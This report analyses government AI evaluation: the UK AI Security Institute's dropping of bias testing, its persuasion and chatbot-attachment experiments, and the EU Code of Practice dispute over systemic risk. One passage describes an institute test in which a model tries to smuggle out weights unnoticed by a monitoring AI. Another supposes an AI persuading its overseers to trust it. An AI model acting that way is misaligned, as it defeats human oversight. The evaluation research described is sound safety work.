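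That last claim is wrong, because DSIT itself had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination in a box headed "Evaluation priorities". Hogarth's version is also hard to reconcile with his own progress report, which gave societal impacts the same prominence as misuse. The founding paper says that "both AI safety and security are in scope", which suggests that the institute's remit was not always limited to security.

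The claim that the work would not change is better supported. The institute had published one bias test, as a demonstration, and then left bias out of its main evaluations for a year. The announcement may have made no difference to the daily work of a security researcher there. Ministers mostly removed an obligation the institute was not meeting, but while that obligation existed, MPs and campaigners could ask why the institute was not meeting it.

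Some of the work did change. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The grants also changed. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first fund under the institute's new name, which offered up to £200,000 per project for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping control of AI systems.

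The criminal misuse team is evidence that the institute did not entirely replace harm-centred work with work on catastrophic risk. Fraud and child sexual abuse harm individuals now, and assessing those harms doesn't require a forecast about future models. Unlike bias, these harms are intended, so they fit easily under "security" and the police already have a duty to deal with them.

Kyle's phrase about "deciding what counts as bias" suggests another reason for the exclusion. A team of security scientists working under a minister is poorly placed to settle disputes about fairness, and a government accused of policing speech would rather not have such a team try. But the career-advice test did not require anyone to settle such a dispute, because the researchers changed the parents' jobs and counted the answers.

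Meyer saw the new name as part of a British effort to align with the Trump administration. That week the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris. The timing makes his interpretation of the announcement plausible, especially of its pointed reference to bias and free speech, which the government could easily have left out. His interpretation explains much less about the institute's tests, which had already narrowed.

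### The critics and the government's answer

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had cut bias from its AI institute's scope without a clear plan to deal with it elsewhere. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

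Past scandals are a better argument for regulating how organisations use AI than for testing frontier models. The institute examined general-purpose LLMs, so it would probably never have looked at a system built for one government office. Birtwistle's point about the missing plan was stronger, because Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias and had not received an answer by the time his article came out.

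Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency support each other, and that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train models, the largest internet platforms would make those decisions alone. The institute never had the power to force companies to disclose their training data, but according to DSIT's founding paper it had considered developing techniques to check such data for bias. Dudfield was therefore describing a real loss, though only of planned work.

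In his letter and statement, Kyle gave the answer Meyer had been waiting for. DSIT would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of "socio-technical solutions" to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are safe and responsible to use. Both could help a company that wants to fix its own product, but Kyle did not say that either would test frontier models.

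A year later, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave MPs and peers a fuller account, which appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He relied mainly on existing law. He said that equality law, data protection law and the Human Rights Act apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that organisations using AI are accountable for discriminatory outputs. Public bodies have an additional duty to consider equality.

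The regulators who enforce these laws include:

- the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which covers the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act
- the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers the use of personal data in every sector
- Ofcom, which covers online safety

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI and none is dedicated to it. Coordination among them is imperfect. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, the peer Chris Holmes describes a forum in which four regulators work together on digital services and AI, but the equality commission is not one of them.

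Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before its release. He cited conditions in data protection law on automated decisions, but said that in most other areas regulators check compliance afterwards. He said the AI Security Institute adds an understanding of models before release, and called this combination an "appropriate starting position".

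The combination leaves a gap in the coverage of bias, because the institute sees models before release but does not look for discrimination, and the regulators that can act on it mostly wait until an organisation is already using the system. In that exchange, Narayan did not name any body that tests frontier models for bias, and Kyle had not named one either.

The career-advice test shows how much could go unaddressed. Sex is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, but social class is not, so the equality commission would have a weak basis for acting on the institute's most striking result. It is also unclear who would complain, because a teenager who gets one recommendation from a chatbot cannot know what it would have recommended to someone with richer parents.

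The institutional arrangement that Kyle's answer relied on has also ended. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up DSIT and moved its functions to other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Policy on misinformation went to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity went to the housing and local government ministry. The fact sheet does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance.

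### The research areas in 2026

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, written in 2025 and still on its website in June 2026, sets out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Staff choose topics partly by whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security.

The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests. It also has specialists work with a model to find the limit of the model's abilities, because automated tests tend to underestimate what a skilled attacker can do. In March 2026 the institute published joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. The agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science.

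The autonomous systems team studies whether people could lose control of AI. It had built 50 tasks to measure whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system tries to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without another AI noticing. The institute was thus still working on the risk of AI "running amok", though Meyer had written in February 2025 that it no longer seemed concerned with it. Kyle had also warned in his letter of risks from the models themselves.

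To test for criminal misuse, the institute and other government bodies wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money from an employer without the auditors noticing. Researchers reworded the requests to create a large set, gave them to various models, and had an LLM sort the answers into refusals, insubstantial help and substantial help. These tests used single text prompts and measured only whether the model complied. To measure uplift, the team planned to compare people using AI with people using internet search.

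Societal resilience was new in 2025 and is the broadest area. Its subjects include over-reliance on AI, unreliable answers that endanger health, disruption to jobs, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and instability when many AI agents interact in a market. The AI Security Institute said it set up the team partly because of the strain on schools and because chatbots had influenced young people towards self-harm. The researchers planned to combine data on how people use AI with interviews and field observation, which would be sociotechnical work in the 2023 plan's sense. In March 2026 they published an analysis of 177,000 tools used by AI agents, to find out what tasks agents perform.

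The human influence team runs experiments on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute was also advertising for a team with the old name, "Societal Impacts". The job advert, *Research Engineer*, describes the team's work as covering crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access or information.

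Most of the social harms that DSIT named in 2023 therefore survive in some form:

| Social harm named in 2023 | Where it appeared in the institute's work by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Psychological effects | Human influence; societal impacts |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human influence |
| Damage to democracy and trust in institutions | Partly, under trust in information and AI-generated content |
| Privacy harms | Marginally, in a study of chatbots that manipulate people into revealing personal information |
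| Biased outputs and reasoning | No research area |
| Systemic discrimination | No research area |

The critics were right about bias, but Meyer's report that the institute had stopped watching societal risks turned out to be wrong. The institute went on to study several that the 2023 paper had not listed, including over-reliance and the effects of AI on the labour market. Its focus on serious risks does not fully explain why bias is missing, because an LLM that gave millions of people worse advice based on their class or sex would cause widespread harm. The agenda allows staff to add such risks, but the minister's instruction makes that unlikely.

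A lack of money is also a poor explanation. The AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2026, several times the American institute's budget. Repeating the career-advice test on each new model would require only some invented profiles and a few thousand prompts.

The institute's agenda still covers career advice. It includes a plan to study whether people who consult AI about their health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. The government could learn more about real effects from this study than from the 2024 test, because the study would involve real users. But the researchers would have to compare the results by class to find out whether the advice is worse for teenagers from poorer families.

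## The UK institute's experiments on persuasion and emotional reliance

The UK institute began its largest experiments on social harm before it changed its name, and continued them afterwards. In these studies, institute staff and university colleagues randomly assign paid participants to different chatbots, then measure how the participants' opinions, actions or feelings change.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

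In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes some chatbots better than others at changing political opinions. They ran three online experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025, with a reported total of 76,977 participants.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, and it averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested.

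Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers also varied the models, their instructions and their training. Some changes made much more difference than others:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
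|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher in models the researchers trained alike, no clear pattern in companies' own |
| Selecting the reply most likely to persuade (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Down 16 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | Down 13 points |

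The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the second model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need access to a leading company's best model.

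Personal information about the user added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, despite widespread concern about messages tailored to individual voters. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The evidence that larger models are more persuasive is weaker than the official summary suggests. The AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that persuasiveness rises with scale in both open and proprietary models. But Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a gain of only 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computing power for models that companies had trained in their own ways, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, which is compatible with no increase.

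The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable factual claims a model made. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The researchers used an LLM with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The LLM rated 81% of them as accurate, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims. In the combination of conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

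This does not mean that false claims persuade people better than true ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, a model that makes more claims may run out of reliable facts. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims are more persuasive.

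### Chatbots against champion debaters

The 2025 experiments compared chatbots with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026, compared chatbots with people who persuade professionally or competitively.

The analysis covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of the four experiments, software randomly matched participants with an AI or human partner who argued for one of ten policy positions. The control group talked to a chatbot about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

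| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
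| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from their own experiment, while the other figures combine several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.)

The debaters chose the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point after the coaching, which could be due to chance.

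The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its messages to close to the debaters' own length and speed. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in about 95 seconds.

This is good evidence that the advantage comes from the volume of information, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't tell which mattered more. The platform also prevented people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may have held the humans back. This is a serious limitation because the AI's lead depends on producing text quickly.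 The researchers also tested only written conversations between strangers, and a friend or a doctor might have done better.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

### Do changed opinions lead to action?

Survey participants can change an answer on a 100-point scale without committing to anything, and the change may not predict what they do later. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war and child poverty. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments. A control group discussed a neutral topic with a chatbot. A signature counted only if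 the participant entered a name and email address on the petition website and submitted it.

The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But versions that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment.

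The instruction to use facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to mobilise existing supporters.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only eight strategies, and their effects on signing were similar, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so a moderate correlation would be hard to detect. The safer conclusion is that opinion scores are not a sound basis for predicting which chatbot will get people to act.

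The fourth experiment in the study of expert persuaders measured donations. Eighteen canvassers from a British fundraising company, which had raised money for Save the Children for years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore be better than professionals at prompting people to act, though the action here cost participants at most £1. Four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

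Effects on opinion also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the political questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that if participants had just been telling them what they wanted to hear, it would be hard to explain why the effect lasted for months. That is a fair argument, but the remaining effect is small and the researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance. The decay suggests that a conversation in the last week of an election campaign would matter far more than one the year before.

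People also might not hold such conversations without pay, since a typical one lasted 14 minutes in the study's first three experiments. They may also resist a chatbot they distrust. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and found it less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Participants in the British study of experts were not warned of political bias.

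### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The institute's main study of emotional reliance examined what happens to people who talk for weeks to an AI that tries to befriend them (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*).

They first needed a way to set how friendly a chatbot was. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers, v, that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They could then change the model's internal state h as it wrote:

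h′ = h + λv

At λ = 0, Llama 3.1 70B behaves normally. At λ = 1, it is very warm and may claim to have feelings or experiences, while at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Setting the personality with λ gives finer control than written instructions and makes it harder for participants to talk the chatbot out of it.

The trial included 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. Each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed personal matters or British politics with it. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

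At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. Participants felt increasingly sad at the end of conversations, particularly with the warmer versions, and people who had used those versions were more interested in having an AI companion in future. When offered a chance to say goodbye at the end, 44% did so, although it took extra time.

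Kirk and colleagues treat this separation of "liking" from "wanting" as a possible early sign of dependence. Some 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. To express the added risk, the researchers used a measure from medicine, the number needed to harm:

NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

p₁ is the share of exposed people who show the pattern, and p₀ is the share of unexposed people who do. The NNH was 23 for a warm chatbot compared with a cold one, or about four extra people in every hundred. It was 11 for a warm chatbot combined with personal conversations, or about nine extra people in every hundred. "Harm" is a strong word here, because the pattern is based on ratings of sadness and enjoyment, not a clinical diagnosis.

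Warm chatbots made no detectable difference to emotional or social health after a month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, and the interval was narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects. Participants who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Like ARIA's field tests, the trial had no group that went without AI. The people who had a single conversation come closest, but the researchers didn't randomly assign participants between that group and the four-week group. The result on health therefore mostly shows that a warm chatbot is no better than a cold one, which is narrower than showing that AI companionship doesn't help. An average for the general population could also hide serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

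People who choose an AI companion may have a different experience. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants reported better wellbeing and fewer symptoms of mental illness, but they also compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show that the AI caused the improvement. It suggests, however, that benefits and dependence can occur together, which an average wellbeing score would not reveal.

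In the trial's opening survey, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute also studied a Reddit forum about Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, users posted more than 30 times as often as usual. Many described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, which is more worrying than the number of posts. That number shows little about dependence, because people complain when any popular service fails.

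### One result, several kinds of harm

Whether the nine-point shift in opinion in the 2025 persuasion study is a harm, and to whom, depends on the reader's concerns.

One concern for users is whether persuasion leaves them with false beliefs. If that is the concern, persuasion can even be beneficial. Stafford calls it "a good thing" in the title of *Language models are persuasive*, and people who change their minds because of accurate facts have arguably learned something. The next test should therefore measure knowledge, and the institute has run one that does. Its researchers compared people who looked up political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. This is compatible with the persuasion results, because looking something up is different from talking to a chatbot that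 has been told to win an argument.

For elections, the number of people reached matters as much as the effect on each. If a campaign drew 1% of voters into conversations that moved them by 10 points, the electorate's average opinion would move by only 0.1 points. Researchers would therefore need to measure how often voters have such conversations, which side pays for them and whether the effect lasts until polling day. In an institute survey, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. They are a large potential audience, but the survey does not show that anyone was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if every campaign had the same AI, the companies that build it could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

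A security researcher might care most about the highest score a model can reach and how cheaply someone else could reproduce it. To that researcher, the most alarming result of 2025 would be the improvement in the small open model, even if nobody has used it to deceive voters. Persuasion may also be linked to loss of control, because an AI with its own goals might persuade its human overseers to trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk to people who audit AI systems, but their participants were members of the public with no duty to resist persuasion. A direct test would need trained auditors who know that the system may be trying to mislead them.

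Official documents classify persuasion in different ways. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists "human influence" alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry, while the report itself puts persuasion and emotional dependence under "Societal impacts". EU rules have a category for harmful manipulation. The UK report's glossary separates "human impact" studies, which measure effects on users, from "human uplift" studies of scientific work. A persuasion study could belong to either group. An uplift study would give some canvassers an AI assistant and measure how many more people they persuaded than canvassers without one. Hackenburg and colleagues instead had the AI do the persuading in place of canvassers.

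The choice also affects what the public can see. The institute released 24 example conversations from the study of experts and withheld the rest, partly because they contained personal data and partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. The second reason is credible, since the researchers had trained persuasive models on such conversations in 2025. But outside researchers who care mainly about users' beliefs would want all the conversations, to check how the institute counted false claims.

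A doctor reading the trial by Kirk and colleagues would probably follow up the participants who showed signs of dependence, using clinical measures. A security official might be more interested in how comfortable participants felt sharing personal information, which averaged 68 out of 100 and was higher with the warmer chatbots. Nobody in the trial exploited that trust, and the persuasion experiments used only brief conversations with unfamiliar chatbots. A combined experiment could test whether people who have grown attached to a chatbot over a month are easier for it to persuade.

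## The EU AI Office and the dispute over which risks are systemic

The US and UK governments can change what their institutes test by issuing new instructions. The EU AI Office instead works under the AI Act, which defines the risks that developers of the most capable models must examine. The definition names fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, but it also contains a condition about advanced capabilities. In 2025, the experts who turned the law into practical guidance interpreted that condition in a way that let each developer decide whether to test for discrimination.

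### What the law counts as systemic

The definition is in Article 3(65) of the Act, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reprint. A systemic risk has three features:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
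- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build products on a model and sell them on.

EU laws begin with recitals, explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), points out that Recital 110 of the AI Act includes harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among its examples of systemic risks. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) says the negotiators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code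 of Conduct, a voluntary international code for AI developers. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and the number of users is one of the criteria.

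Article 55 gives providers, the companies that put these models on the market, four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red teaming); assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack. The definition of systemic risk determines how much of this work concerns weapons and how much concerns discrimination.

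### How the list of risks changed

The Act provides for a code of practice to spell out these duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it and revised each draft after participants commented, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part.

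| Version | Risks every signatory must examine | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider an additional list, including privacy and child sexual abuse material |
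| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Discrimination, privacy and abusive imagery move to an optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories draw up their own list, using examples that include non-discrimination, then decide which risks are systemic |

Some critics thought the first draft already favoured catastrophic risk. CDT (2024) objected that the draft dealt with bias last and narrowly, despite extensive research on bias in existing models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, warned in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that risks better supported by recent evidence would get too few resources. It also worried that providers would handle those risks badly if they tested only the model and ignored the context of use.

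The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains large-scale discrimination with two examples. Many organisations might use a model in high-stakes automated decisions, or developers might build products on a model that all inherit its discriminatory patterns. The experts excluded deliberate misuse from this category.

The experts also listed their criteria for choosing the risks. One was that a risk should be specific to high-impact capabilities, which critics later blamed for the removal of discrimination. The experts had kept discrimination when they applied this condition in December 2024, but they took it off the compulsory list when they applied the condition again three months later, although the legal definition had not changed.

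In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might fit better in its own guidelines than in the Code, which may help explain why the list was unstable. Every provider has to follow the Act, whether or not it signs the Code, so the Office wanted everyone to interpret "systemic risk" in the same way.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required a provider to add a risk beyond the four compulsory ones only if the provider could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT thought this actively discouraged providers from looking at risks to fundamental rights.

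The final text is somewhat stricter about the process. Providers must consider five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on a long list of examples, but they still decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

### What a provider must do about discrimination

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers that don't sign must show compliance with the Act by other means and may face more scrutiny from regulators. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign because it thought the Code could harm innovation in Europe.

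A signatory first lists risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It must consider research, past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office. It then examines the nature and causes of each risk. The Code's list of possible causes includes "discriminatory bias" alongside tendencies to make things up and to seek power. Finally, the signatory decides whether each risk has the three features in the legal definition.

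Two providers could follow this procedure carefully and reach opposite answers. One might reason that much weaker models also recommend lower salaries for women, so the problem isn't specific to advanced models, and decide not to test for it. The other might reason that employers hand over hiring decisions only to highly capable models, so it takes advanced capabilities to turn a biased answer into large-scale discrimination. That provider would test for the bias.

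The decision has large consequences, as a comparison with the four specified risks shows:

| Step in the final Code | The four specified risks | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Always | Only if the provider concludes that it is systemic |
| Test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Yes | Only if identified as systemic |
| Set a limit on acceptable risk | Measurable levels based on the model's capabilities | If identified, capability levels or other suitable criteria |
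| Bring in independent evaluators | Normally | Normally, if identified as systemic |
| Hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable | Yes | Only if identified as systemic |

The option of using other criteria makes sense for discrimination because bias is a tendency of a model rather than a skill that it acquires by degrees. A provider can define a level of hacking ability that would be too dangerous, but for bias it could instead set a maximum difference between groups in a hiring audit. The Code doesn't specify one, so a provider would have to choose among fairness measures that can conflict, as an organisation using NIST's Generative AI Profile would.

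The evaluation methods in the Code would suit tests for both social harm and catastrophic risk. They include question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies, and providers can also gather evidence about effects on vulnerable groups through surveys and community consultations. A provider could do sociotechnical testing under the Code, but it could also comply without testing for discrimination.

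Some duties remain in either case. CDT notes that providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A provider could therefore have to report discrimination it never tested for, if it learned of the breach. The third draft also required providers to document how they looked for bias in their training data. They had to give this information to the authorities, but not to the companies that build products on the model.

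### The argument for leaving the decision to providers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement that the chairs of the expert groups issued with the final Code. The chairs called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the law's definition. Their immediate concern was the number of companies covered. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the computing threshold. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

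The third draft included another reason, which CDT quotes. The experts recognised that the optional risks were serious but thought that other parts of the Act and other EU laws would address them better. Together, the two reasons make an argument like this:

1. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.
2. Discrimination is generally not specific to them, presumably because weaker models discriminate too.
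3. Providers should therefore have to test for discrimination only if they find a link to advanced capabilities in their own model.
4. Other laws deal with discrimination, so people affected by AI keep their protection.

The Act's lead negotiators rejected this reasoning in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. Children's rights, digital rights and research groups supported them in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter whose signatories include the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe.

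### Must the risk come from advanced capabilities?

According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the negotiators argued that risks to human rights can be systemic simply because so many people use a model. CDT similarly argued from the structure of the law that once a model is powerful enough to fall under the rules, its provider should examine the serious harms it could cause. Under the experts' reading, the provider has to assess advanced capabilities twice, first to find out whether the rules cover the model and again for each risk.

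The chairs have the better case on the wording of Article 3(65). The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the model. Reach appears later in the sentence, as one way such a risk can have a significant impact, so wide use can't replace the link to capabilities. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of their intent, but they wrote it after the law came into force, and other people have to be able to rely on the text.

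Other parts of the Act support the critics. The negotiators had little reason to name discrimination in Recital 110 if they thought it would rarely qualify as a systemic risk. The chairs could answer that the recital shows only that discrimination can be systemic, which the final Code allows.

The power to designate models by their impact is harder to reconcile with making some risks optional. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues use DeepSeek's R1 as an example. By DeepSeek's account, R1 would fall below the computing threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because of its number of users. If DeepSeek then signed the third draft, it would have to examine weapons and loss of control, while examining harmful bias would be optional. It would be odd to regulate a model because so many people use it but not require its provider to study the harms that come from wide use.

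A court could reasonably accept either reading, since the chairs' follows the definition more closely and the critics' fits better with the Act as a whole.

### Is discrimination specific to advanced models?

Even if the chairs are right about the definition, "specific to" could cover only risks that less advanced models don't create, or it could also cover risks that advanced capabilities make substantially worse.

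The strict reading would exclude discrimination, but it would probably also exclude manipulation, one of the four specified risks. The UK institute's experiments showed that a small open model can match an older version of GPT-4o at persuasion. The looser reading would keep manipulation, because newer commercial models can be more persuasive than older ones, but then the experts would need a reason to treat discrimination differently.

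CDT offered evidence that discrimination can also get worse as models improve. It cited research on African American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This challenges the idea that bias is unrelated to capability, but it covers only one dialect in one country, and a larger model is not necessarily one of the most advanced. Other audits have found that the size and direction of bias vary with the cue, so it would be risky to assume that bias generally increases with capability.

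The critics also appealed to international agreement. The Hiroshima Code mentions harmful bias, and the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led while chairing one of the EU Code of Practice's working groups, treats biased outputs as an established harm. These sources show that experts take AI bias seriously, but they are weaker evidence that bias is specific to advanced capabilities. In the passage that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quote, the Hiroshima Code commits organisations only to "devote attention to" such risks, which could mean much less than testing.

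Arguing that bias is an established harm may even help the other side. Researchers have measured bias for years in ordinary systems, and under the strict reading of the definition, that history counts against classifying it as systemic. Loss of control has much less evidence, but it fits the definition easily because people associate it with future, more capable models. NIST, by contrast, required existing evidence for the risks in its Generative AI Profile, which as a result covers bias but not loss of control.

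### Do other laws cover discrimination?

The third draft referred to the AI Act's rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as recruitment software, and to three other EU laws. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

| Law | What it offers | The gap CDT identified |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | The maker of the system must manage risks to fundamental rights and check its data for bias | The maker may be unable to fix a bias in someone else's model, and many systems are not high-risk |
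| General Data Protection Regulation | Limits on the use of personal data | Whether it applies to a trained model depends on the case |
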